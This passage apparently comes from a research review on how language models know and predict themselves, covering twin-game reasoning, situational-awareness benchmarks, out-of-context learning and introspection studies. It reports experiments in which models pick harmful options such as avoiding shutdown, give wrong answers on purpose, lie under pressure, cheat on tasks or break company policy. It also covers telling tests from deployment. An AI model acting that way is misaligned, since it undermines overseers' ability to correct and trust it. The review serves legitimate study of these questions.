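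Their main example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. An AI system plays one round against another player, and each can cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The system has conclusive proof that the other player is an exact copy of it.

Suppose the evidence is weaker, and the system thinks it 90% likely that the two players will make the same choice but has no idea yet which one. The table compares its beliefs with those of a system that is equally unsure about each player's choice but treats the two choices as unrelated.

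| This system | Other player | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 45% | 25% |
| Cooperates | Defects | 5% | 25% |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5% | 25% |
| Defects | Defects | 45% | 25% |

Before choosing, both systems assign a 50% probability to the other player cooperating, with a log loss of 1 bit. Once the first system has chosen to cooperate, it can raise that probability to 45/50, or 90%, which lowers its expected loss to 0.47 bits. The reduction of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between the two choices, the same quantity that earlier measured the value of knowing one's own algorithm. The second system's choice provides no information about the other player's, so its expected loss stays at 1 bit.

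Relating the two players improves prediction only if they choose alike. If both cooperate, the first system's total loss on the two choices is −log₂ 0.45, or 1.15 bits, compared with 2 bits for the second. If they choose differently, the first system loses 4.32 bits and the second still loses 2. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, averaged over the universes the agent considers possible, related beliefs never do worse than the unrelated beliefs obtained by separating them. This average, like the earlier one for the value of a fact, uses the agent's own probabilities.

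The forecast can also change the choice. For the first system, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 points, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2 points. For the second system, cooperating is worth 1 point and defecting is worth 2. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth more whenever the system expects a match with more than 75% probability.

Under orthodox game theory, the system should defect even against an exact copy, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice and defecting earns 1 point more whatever the copy does. On the evidential view, exact copies can't choose differently, so the system is choosing between 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Meulemans and colleagues adopt this view because it allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and because it fits current AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and aren't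 easily made to reason about interventions. Neither reason will persuade someone who thinks defecting is the rational choice. Both sides can accept the 90% forecast and still disagree about whether the system should count it as a reason to cooperate.

In this case, the system needs to know very little about its construction to predict what its copy will do. It doesn't need to read or simulate its code. The sentence "the other player runs the same code as you" is enough, and it avoids the regress because the system can forecast the copy's choice from the choice it has to make anyway. The system also needs to know which player it is, which it learns from the word "you". A system that knew only that two players called M-1 and M-2 had the same code, and not that it was M-1, couldn't use its own choice as evidence about M-2.

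A system can't always predict what its copy will choose from its own choice, even if both run the same code. If each copy chooses by tossing a separate coin, and the system already knows this, it learns nothing about the other copy's choice from its own. Copies of a language model often sample their words at random, and they may have different prompts. The system's own choice is the strongest evidence about the other's when the system doesn't yet know what its code will do, and when the code does the same thing for both copies.

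### What the guarantees need

The central theorem for these agents is another convergence result. If an agent gives some probability to the true universe, itself included, its forecasts of its own actions and observations converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues prove in two ways that hypotheses with this property exist. One proof extends reflective oracles, and the other replaces them with a predictor that can handle universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Both constructions are idealized, with hypotheses that cover every computable universe.

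Convergence takes a long history, so in a one-round game like the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the system's forecast depends entirely on what it believed or was told beforehand. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses would supply the right sort of belief. A universe with two similar agents takes less text to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the description can serve for both. They prove that a Solomonoff-style prior always relates the agent to its surroundings to some degree. Hubinger similarly argues that a simple network would use the same machinery for itself and its self-model, but that argument is a guess about gradient descent rather than a theorem about an ideal predictor.

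They note that the strength of the relation sets only an upper limit on the loss, and that in some examples a strongly related set of beliefs gives exactly the same forecasts as an unrelated one. The true universe also includes the agent, so an agent with different starting beliefs may act differently and so have a different universe to predict.

Accurate forecasts also do not ensure good choices. When such agents play each other repeatedly, each ends up with nearly correct beliefs about what actually happens and acts in the best way given those beliefs. But its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong forever. An agent convinced that any change of strategy would be disastrous will never change its strategy, even if that strategy is poor, so it will never find out that it was wrong.

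Real systems have no reflective oracle and can't consider every computable universe, so none of these theorems applies to them directly. The reasoning about copies requires much weaker assumptions. A language model learns to predict text in which its own replies alternate with other people's, so one set of weights predicts both, and two instances of the model are as close to exact copies as engineers can make them. Researchers can test whether a model uses these facts when told that it is facing a copy.

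## Giving a language model facts about itself

The most direct way to find out whether a construction fact helps is to ask a model the same questions with and without the fact in its prompt. Researchers have done this with the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* describes an early version from 2023 with two sets of questions. The influence questions were about how a model can and can't affect the world. For the stages questions, the model read a piece of text and had to say where it would be likely to see such text: in pre-training, in fine-tuning on example replies, in testing or in deployment. Only the most capable models beat chance. Telling the models in the prompt that they were large language models raised scores on the influence questions by 9 to 21 percentage points, but had mixed effects on the stages questions.

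Twenty-one points is a large gain for one short statement, but the statement may not have taught the model anything about what language models can do. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an item from the later dataset that asks which plan for persuading someone is "more viable for you": replying thoughtfully to their messages, or relying on charm, wit and beauty. People wrote most of the first-person text that models learn from, so a model without other information might answer as a person would. The extra statement supplies self-location by specifying who "you" refers to. Researchers could test whether that is all it does by asking which plan is more viable for a large language model. If the model then scored as well as it did with the extra statement, it already had the knowledge and only needed to connect it with the word "you".

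The statement can add less to the stages questions. One of them asks at what stage of "your development process" the model would have encountered a text, and offers pre-training and supervised fine-tuning among the answers, so any reader can already tell that it is addressed to a language model.

In 2024 Laine and colleagues expanded the dataset to 16 tasks in seven categories, with over 13,000 questions by the count in the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). The new tasks include recognising one's own writing and predicting one's own behaviour, although according to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) none of them requires a model to simulate its own execution. A smaller version, SAD-mini, has 2,904 multiple-choice questions in five tasks. Inspect Evals' *SAD*, a public reimplementation of that version, includes results from December 2025 for two models that Anthropic released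 in 2024:

| Task | Claude 3 Haiku, plain prompt | Claude 3 Opus, reminded that it is a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where a person's usual answer is wrong for a model | 60% | 95% |
| Facts about language models | 79% | 86% |
| Influence | 58% | 84% |
| Stages, four options | 30% | 47% |
| Stages, evaluation or not | 50% | 52% |

The columns differ in both model and prompt, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reminder. The rows also measure different things. The first mainly tests whether the model answers as an AI, since it can lose points by answering as a person, and the second tests recall. The last is closest to a forecast, because the model has to judge whether its answer is likely to feed into an evaluation. Opus scored at chance on it even with the reminder.

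Newer models do better overall. TakeOverBench, a public tracker of test results, lists SAD-mini scores of 67% for Claude 3 Opus, 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5. It gives no scores by task and no details of the prompt. But a model that got everything right in the first three tasks and guessed in both stages tasks would score between 72% and 79%, depending on the weight of each task. Claude Opus 4.5 must therefore have done better than guessing on the stages questions. Similarly, Li and colleagues compared 18 models, including GPT-5, with 36 people on 13 abilities, and judging the stage was the only one on which the median model beat the people. These scores show that models have become better at recognising their situation, but not whether a fact in the prompt helped them.

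### Facts in the training text

A fact in the prompt is right beside the question, but M has to retrieve the paper on its architecture from its training when a user asks about "bookkeeper" without mentioning the paper. *Taken out of context* tested this kind of retrieval, called out-of-context reasoning, with seven invented chatbots. One, called Pangolin, answers every question in German. Another, Aardvark, replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of the seven chatbots, with no examples of their answers, then asked the models how a particular chatbot would answer a given question.

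Their first attempt failed. They trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, and its behaviour matched the description in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training. They attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Examples of other chatbots doing other tasks didn't help unless the training text also contained paraphrases. With such examples included, paraphrasing a tenth of the descriptions was enough to beat the untrained model.

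Accuracy also rose with model size, in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. Part of this rise is unrelated to memory, since larger models did the tasks better even with the description in the prompt. But even the smallest models learned to answer new forms of the question about what each chatbot does, though they were much worse at behaving that way themselves. M has the same problem with its letter counts.

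In a harder version, the prompt gave only the company that made the chatbot. One set of training documents linked the company to Pangolin, another linked Pangolin to German, and no document contained both facts. The best model scored 9%. M would have to make a similar connection between "I am M" and "M counts letters badly". Chatbot training may make the first fact much easier to retrieve than an invented company's product list. The wording of documents could matter too. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on a sentence like "Smith was the mayor of Icardsville" did not become more likely to give Smith's name when asked who the mayor was. A model might therefore learn that M has a certain design without becoming more likely to name M when it reads about that design.

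These experiments show that a description in training text can change how a model behaves when something in the prompt points to that description. A system would need this ability to use facts about itself, but the ability doesn't require a concept of itself. The experiments didn't test self-location, because GPT-3 isn't Pangolin and a single model played all seven chatbots.

Real training text also contains false and outdated claims about AI systems. To test whether models learn which sources are more reliable, Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots to two invented news outlets. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included an unattributed description that matched one outlet's. When these descriptions matched TechNews's 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. But the model only had to state each chatbot's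 task, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

A description can also greatly reduce the trial and error a model needs. In another experiment, a small LLaMA model wrote film reviews and received up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The prompts were in English and didn't mention German. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. A model trained on the same text without those descriptions never learned to get the bonus. By the end, the first model tended to write in German even when the prompt named another chatbot, so writing in German had become a habit that no longer depended on the description.

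Berglund and colleagues also describe a case in which habits learned from examples would not be enough. Suppose many texts in the training data are followed by a hash, a short code that a program computes from the text, and the program appears elsewhere in the data. With a good enough hash function, a model can't learn to predict the next code from examples alone, but the program determines it exactly. The case shows that experience with a dataset can't always replace a description of it. It is weaker evidence about what models will learn, because a network would have to run the program within the limited computation it has for each token.

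Later work has looked at the opposite direction, from behaviour to description. According to the summary in Long and Teplica's *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on risky economic decisions or insecure code, and the models then accurately described their own risky behaviour, although the training data contained no such description. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), by contrast, finds that ordinary models describe themselves generically, and it fine-tunes four base models on their own measured behaviour to test whether this improves their self-descriptions. The two findings are compatible because a trained-in taste for risk is a large and unusual trait, whereas most models answer yes to much the same questions, so a description of the typical model already fits each of them fairly well.

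### Descriptions that make themselves true

Pangolin's description became accurate because a model read it, and the same could happen with a description of M. Suppose M recommends the Thai restaurant on half of all Fridays, and its next training run includes many articles claiming that M recommends it 90% of the time. If M picks up the habit, the articles will be right. M's log loss when predicting its own recommendation could fall from 1 bit to 0.47, but so could the log loss of anyone else who had read the articles. The articles would have made M easier to predict, much as an announcement of 0% did for the petrol station.

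In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the training text about AI. For one model they filtered out most discussion of AI systems. For two others they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved either well or badly. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two options, one of which was harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered scenarios like those in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

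| Training text | Harmful choices, covered scenarios | Harmful choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These models had only been pre-trained, so all they did was predict text. When a model predicted what an AI assistant would choose, that prediction was also its own choice as an AI assistant, so text that changed the prediction also changed the behaviour.

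The evidence is much stronger for good behaviour than for bad. A model that picked at random would choose the harmful option half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% on scenarios with about 2,800 matching documents each could be a drift towards guessing. On new scenarios there was no rise. The falls to 9% and 6% are much too large to explain that way, and the improvement persisted after further training. When all the models had been given the same example conversations and preference training, and a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the good examples chose the harmful option in 9% of the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with the bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, so models don't simply copy whatever they have read about AI.

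None of this made the models better predictors of other things. Tice and colleagues report that training on the good examples lowered average performance on seven general tests by up to 4 percentage points. They reasonably consider this a small loss in exchange for better behaviour, but a benefit to accuracy would have raised the scores. However, the documents described how AI systems behave, not how engineers had built these particular models.

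The difference matters for facts that let a system correct an error. Reading about a tokenizer doesn't change the tokenizer. But the description of Albatross, one of the invented chatbots, led models to give wrong answers on purpose, so reading that M gets 40% of its letter counts right could conceivably change how M counts.

### Telling a model that it faces a copy

A construction fact can also be about another player, for example that an opponent runs the same code. Two groups of experiments with games have tested whether models use such facts.

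Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used a game in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects others to pick at random, and so to average 50, should pick 33. Someone who expects others to reason that far should pick 22, and if everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely, they all pick 0. Kim asked 28 models to play against humans, against "other AI models" and against "AI models like you", with 50 trials of each. In 21 of the models, the median guess was clearly lower against AI models than against humans. Across those 21 models, the median was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI opponent.

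Kim calls this self-awareness, but the whole drop from 20 to 0 could come from a general belief that AI systems reason well, even if the model had no idea that it is one. Only the change in guesses between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" bears on self-knowledge, and that change was small. The average guess fell in 20 of the 21 models, but the median fell in just 8, partly because many were already guessing 0.

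The models had no actual opponents, but Kim's published averages allow a rough check of how good their guesses were. If all 28 models had played each other using their answers to the "other AI models" prompt, the average would have been about 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose median guess was 5, would have come closest. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and o3, had a median guess of 0. Kim describes this as strategic mastery, but these models would have been well below the winning number because they overestimated the other models.

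Against a large group of their own copies, the same twelve would have done very well. None of them averaged as much as 1 when the prompt said "like you", so the winning number would have been below 0.7 in each case. Their typical guess was 0 both times, however. It would have been more accurate against copies because the copies also guess low, and the models hadn't needed to change their forecast. GPT-4o did change its guess, from 15 to 11, but a group of its copies would have averaged 11.6, which makes the winning number 7.7. (If the copies were certain to pick the same number, any number would tie, and being sure of this would give a model no reason to go lower.)

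Long and Teplica used a game with a clearer link between forecast and choice. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and split evenly. A player gets back 0.8 points for each point it contributes, losing 0.2. If the other player matches its contribution, both get back 1.6 points for each point they contributed. If M treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's, it should contribute when it expects the copy to put in at least a quarter of a point more for each extra point M puts in.

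The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing a model with its own name. The second statement was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. The name changed average contributions by up to about 4 points in the first study. When told they were playing themselves, three of the four models generally gave more if instructed to be selfish and less if instructed to put the common good first. The increase fits a player that expects its copy to do the same, but the decrease doesn't, because matching contributions are good for both players. When the researchers reworded the prompts, removing the reminders of the opponent's name and the request for reasons, the differences were mostly below 1 point and the pattern for selfish instructions largely disappeared.

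In the third study the statement was true, and four copies of the same model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when shown its own name. Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Seven of the 12 comparisons across models and instructions were significant.

Two features of the design make the results hard to interpret. No prompt named a different model, so part of the effect could come from seeing any name at all. Also, a model can infer from "You will play a game with Claude Sonnet 4" that it is playing a copy of itself only if it knows it is Claude Sonnet 4. In one written explanation, Sonnet 4 took its own name as a sign that it was playing "another AI".

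The models played differently in both experiments. It is unknown whether they became better at predicting their opponents, because neither Kim nor Long and Teplica asked them for forecasts. Each experiment could have added one question per round, asking how many points the other player would contribute. Researchers could then compare the errors in these forecasts with the true name, a false name, and no name.

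### True facts against false ones

None of these experiments gave models true and false facts about their construction and compared the accuracy of their predictions. Inspect Evals came closest in 2025, when it corrected the year in a longer version of its reminder, which contains the sentence "It is currently 2024". The correction changed the influence scores of GPT-5 and its smallest variant by less than half a percentage point, well within noise. But the year has little bearing on the test questions, and it isn't a fact about the model's construction.

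A proper test could use M's letter counts. One prompt would include the true statement that M receives text in chunks of several letters, another the false statement that M receives every letter separately, and a third an irrelevant statement of the same length. With each prompt, M would count letters and give its confidence. It would also answer unrelated questions, such as whether it will rain in Lisbon. If the true statement lowers M's confidence from 90% to 40%, M's average loss on the counts falls by about half. If the false statement raises M's confidence to 99%, the loss nearly doubles, to 3.99 bits. Neither statement should change the loss on the unrelated questions. Effects this large would be obvious after about 100 counts.

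M would also become less confident, and score better, if the prompt falsely claimed that a software fault had damaged its ability to count. Some false statements should therefore give M a reason to be less confident and others a reason to be more confident, with both kinds used on tasks where M is overconfident and on tasks where it is too cautious. Researchers should also record M's actual counts, since a statement about its weaknesses could make it count more carefully, or worse.

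A further prompt would test self-location by giving the true statement about a different system, K, and making clear that M works differently. M's confidence in its own counts should then stay the same. If it drops, M is probably reacting to the mention of trouble with letters, regardless of which system has it.

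## Whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than others can

To study self-knowledge alone, researchers usually ask a model to predict its own behaviour rather than its success at a task, because they can check the prediction by running the model.

Chatbots predict their own behaviour whenever they continue text they have written. In pre-training, M predicts text that others wrote. In a conversation, software picks a token at random according to M's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs M again, so M is soon predicting how its own words will continue. At the standard temperature, nobody can beat M's forecast of the very next token. If M gives "Thai" a probability of 80%, the software picks "Thai" 80% of the time, and M's average loss of 0.72 bits is the lowest possible for anyone who can't see the random draw, even if M has no information about who is writing. At other temperatures,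 the software sharpens or flattens M's probabilities before it picks.

It is harder for a model to forecast a property of its answer than the answer itself. If a user asks whether its recommendation would begin with a vowel, the model has to use information about the recommendation to produce a different answer. A model could also make a forecast come true by stating it. If its reply opens with "I'll recommend the Thai place", it will probably go on to do so, because those words are now part of the text it is continuing. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the forecast and the behaviour in separate conversations.

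A correct prediction is weak evidence that a model M can predict its own behaviour better than others can. Any capable model can predict that M will give 6 as the second digit of 9 × 4, because the multiplication is easy. If M completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a predictor that always answers "even" will be right 80% of the time without looking at the sequences. And if most chatbots, given a choice of restaurants, recommend the Thai one, M could predict its own recommendation from general information about chatbots. A good test therefore compares M with a predictor that always gives the most common answer, and with another model that has the same information about M.

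### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made both comparisons with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. A typical question began "Suppose you were asked the following", gave an ordinary prompt, and then asked about a property of the answer, such as its second character, whether it was an even number, or whether it favoured getting richer. The researchers asked about a property because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the opening words and simply respond to the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

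Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as the predictor that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 of these questions, using the property of the model's actual answer as the correct response. The training prompts included unfinished Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries or colours to continue, science questions, and choices about wealth and power. The test covered the same properties with other kinds of prompts, such as story openings, lists of animals and exam questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on the test prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of that rise may only reflect a greater willingness to answer, because the models had refused about half of the hypothetical questions before fine-tuning, and the researchers marked every refusal as wrong.

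Refusals matter much less in the comparison between two fine-tuned models, which rarely refused. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to predict its own answers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict Llama's, using the same number and mix of questions. On the test prompts, Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted them with 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the gap can't come from one model simply being better at such questions. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 points.

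More examples probably wouldn't have let GPT-4o catch up. When the researchers varied the amount of training data, its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

### One question from prompt to score

In one prompt, the model has to continue a story for two sentences after the line "She would often find herself in conversation with the ghost of an old beggar." In Binder and colleagues' example, the continuation begins "The ghost would regale her with tales", so its second character is h. In a separate conversation, the model reads the same prompt, followed by the question "What is the second character of the response you gave?" It answers "h", so the prediction counts as correct. The self-prediction score is the percentage of test questions on which the model's prediction matches its response. For the cross-prediction score, the other model answers the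 second question, and the researchers compare its answer with the first model's continuation.

A match on this prompt isn't very impressive. Stories often continue with "The", "She", "There" or "When", which all have h as their second letter, so a predictor might do well on story openings by always answering "h". Researchers learn more from prompts that a model would continue in an unusual way.

Binder and colleagues also tested calibration. In their example, a model that has to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. A predictor that gives those probabilities has an average log loss of 0.88 bits. One that identifies the more likely letter but gives it 95% and the other letter 5% averages 1.35 bits.

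On lists of animals, the average gap between Llama's predicted probabilities for the second letter and the real frequencies fell from 23.0 percentage points before training to 8.7 afterwards. When another model trained on Llama's answers made the predictions, the gap was 21.3 points. The training examples gave only Llama's most likely answer, with no direct information about how often it would say something else, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to memorised facts. But Llama had a clear advantage on only two of the four properties compared, and had none when predicting, for example, which of two options it would choose in an ethical question.

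In another test, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among them. This also changed its answers to other prompts. Where its answer had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had only memorised facts about its old answers, its predictions should have kept matching them. However, models lost the ability to predict themselves when the researchers used more of Claude's answers.

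### Working out the answer internally

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation, which means working out the beginning of the answer internally and then reading off the property they were asked about. In the researchers' illustration, a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". One layer of the network computes "Fuji", as it would if the model were continuing the sentence, and a later layer extracts the "u". The researchers didn't look inside the networks to check whether this happens.

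In his argument with Maxwell, Hubinger expected a network to use the same machinery to make predictions and to model itself. Self-simulation would be an example of this. Self-simulation doesn't lead to an infinite regress, because the model simulates its answer to the sentence about the mountain, not its answer to the question about itself.

It would also explain why the models failed on long replies. Even with training, most did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, whether their film review would be positive, or how many words they would use. A model writes a long reply over hundreds of runs of the network, each depending on the words from earlier runs, and it can't fit all of that computation into the single run in which it makes its forecast.

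On some questions, a model predicted its own behaviour no better than another model did, though both did well. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when a user replied "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common answer. But GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Llama's tendency to change its answer was presumably clear enough in the training examples for either model to learn. Training GPT-4o to predict itself also did not clearly improve its ability to coordinate with copies of itself.

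### Privileged access or similarity

Kokotajlo's proposed test called for two very similar models, but Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways that fine-tuning on 30,000 questions wouldn't remove. GPT-4o might predict Llama less well than Llama predicts itself simply because of these differences. In that case, a model nearly identical to Llama should predict Llama almost as well as Llama does.

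Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity between models. They tested 21 open models without fine-tuning and measured in two ways how strongly each model preferred one sentence to another. The direct measure used the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences. For example, if a model gave "The cats chase Tim" 16 times the probability of "The cats chases Tim", its direct preference would be log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The other measure used the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model has privileged access to its probabilities, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

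A model's probabilities are the best possible forecast of its own next word, but the tested models' answers were no closer to their own probabilities than to those of the same model trained from a different random starting point. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities was weak, never above 0.25 on the grammar questions. In a second experiment, models were asked to choose the better next word in Wikipedia sentences, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, and again there was no sign that they reported their own probabilities better.

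The result is limited because the only models with different random starting points were small, at 7 or 13 billion weights, and the weak correlations leave little room for an advantage to appear. It also doesn't contradict the findings in *Looking Inward* on models without fine-tuning, most of which predicted themselves poorly too. The two papers differ mainly over why fine-tuning helped. Researchers could settle that by fine-tuning Llama and a near-twin on Llama's answers. If the twin also reached 48.5%, Llama's advantage would come from similarity. If the twin stopped near 35%, the advantage would come from something that even a near-twin lacks.

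Fine-tuning may not always be necessary. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asked models to estimate how often they would give various outputs, and asked every other model in the group to estimate this too. Without special training, models were generally better at estimating their own outputs than other models were (p = 0.021, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty). Similarity could again explain the result.

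*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a reasonable compromise, which is that models do model themselves best, because each has access to the abstractions it has learned, but that this doesn't show they are explicitly aware of their own processing. The source of the advantage matters less for prediction, since Llama may still be the best predictor of its own one-word answers if nobody has a nearly identical model available.

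### What an outsider could find out as cheaply

Researchers also disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access to one's own states. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if its internal state causes it to describe that state accurately. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition includes too much. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. His body temperature causes his report that he has a fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

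They require instead that the model's process be more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. An outsider can give the beggar's ghost prompt to Llama directly and read the second character of its reply. That takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question, and at temperature zero it should give the right letter essentially every time instead of 48.5% of the time. Applied strictly, the definition seems to exclude the results in *Looking Inward*, although Song and colleagues cite them as evidence of privileged access.

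Binder and colleagues accept that their task has no practical use for this reason. A self-forecast would be useful if it took much less compute than running the model, as it might for a long story or a week of work on a software project. But the models failed to predict their own long replies.

In the temperature experiments by Song and colleagues, neither a model nor an outsider judged the setting better than chance, so their equal performance is weak evidence about tasks that models can do.

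Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but they think introspection in a strong sense requires more. The model would also have to represent something about its own representations, for example that it produced an answer by guessing. A model that arrives at "Fuji" and picks out the u is using its internal states, but it also uses them to decide whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. The distinction matters for claims about self-awareness but less for accuracy, because a correct forecast lowers the loss whether or not the model represents how it reached it.

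### Reports of tendencies and decision weights

Predicting single answers is a narrow kind of self-knowledge. The models that Betley and colleagues trained to take risks could also describe their general tendency to do so. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that such a model either has some access to its new tendency or learned to describe itself as risk-seeking while it learned to take risks.

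The second possibility wouldn't require the model to examine itself. The Song, Mahowald and Hu paper suggests that pre-training text may already associate insecure code with people who say they write it, so training a model on such code could also lead it to describe itself that way. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes related work by Bozoukov and colleagues, who found that a vector (a direction in the network's activity) specific to the tendency's content can capture the process. That fits the idea that training makes one change that affects both the behaviour and the description, though it doesn't prove it.

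Plunkett and colleagues asked models for much more detailed reports. They invented 100 characters, each of whom buys one kind of thing, and gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the purchase. Macbeth, for example, buys flats. Suppose he gives size a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, and is choosing between two flats that are equal in their other features. Flat A scores 0.9 for size and 0.8 for ceiling height, so its total is 72 − 32 = 40. Flat B scores 0.6 and 0.1, so its total is 48 − 4 = 44, and Macbeth picks B. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without ever showing the models the weights.

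They then estimated the weights the models used from a new set of choices, and asked the models in separate conversations to report them. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which hadn't been trained on the earlier choices, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result. When Plunkett and colleagues also trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved reports about preferences the models had before the experiment.

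The models had therefore turned examples of choices into fairly accurate numbers. But the original models knew nothing about Macbeth's choices, so they weren't informed outsiders. A harder comparison would give another model the same 50 choices and ask it for the weights. Statistical software can recover weights from enough choices, which is how the researchers measured the real ones. Singh and colleagues add that the reports might come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. And most of the reports were about characters the model was playing, so it could make them without identifying any of those characters as itself.

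### A larger test on nine behaviours

*Strangers to Themselves* tested whether models could predict broader tendencies, such as how often they would do something in different situations. Its nine sets of tests covered behaviours such as discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks, and the models tested included recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one set, a user disputes the model's correct answers to exam questions, and the model has to predict how often it will give in on each exam subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its forecasts could not show where it would give in more often.

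The main measure was the correlation between the predicted and real rates, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. Each model answered questions about itself and about "capable AI agents in general". The table also gives the correlation between a model's real rates and the average of the other models' predictions about themselves.

| What the models saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
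|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking a model about itself didn't. The last column somewhat exaggerates the value of asking other models, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison takes the forecasts each model made after seeing the questions and correlates them with every model's behaviour. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, a very small advantage for self-prediction.

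A null result like this would mean little if the models all behaved alike, since there would be nothing individual to predict. To estimate how much there was, the researchers took r, the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c, the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The share of reliable variation that other models don't account for is then

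1 − (r/c)²

If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, for example, the share would be 56%. In the experiment it was about 4% for exam performance, because the models mostly found the same subjects difficult, but up to 97% in tests of whether an AI agent breaks company policy. There was plenty to know in some of the tests. (The agent tests are hard to forecast for another reason, because the model sees only the start of a long task.)

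After allowing for the average behaviour of other models, forecasts from models that had seen the questions still correlated weakly (0.12) with their own rates, though some of that could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. Naming the model as the subject consistently shifted forecasts in the wrong direction. Where a high rate was harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The most advanced models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

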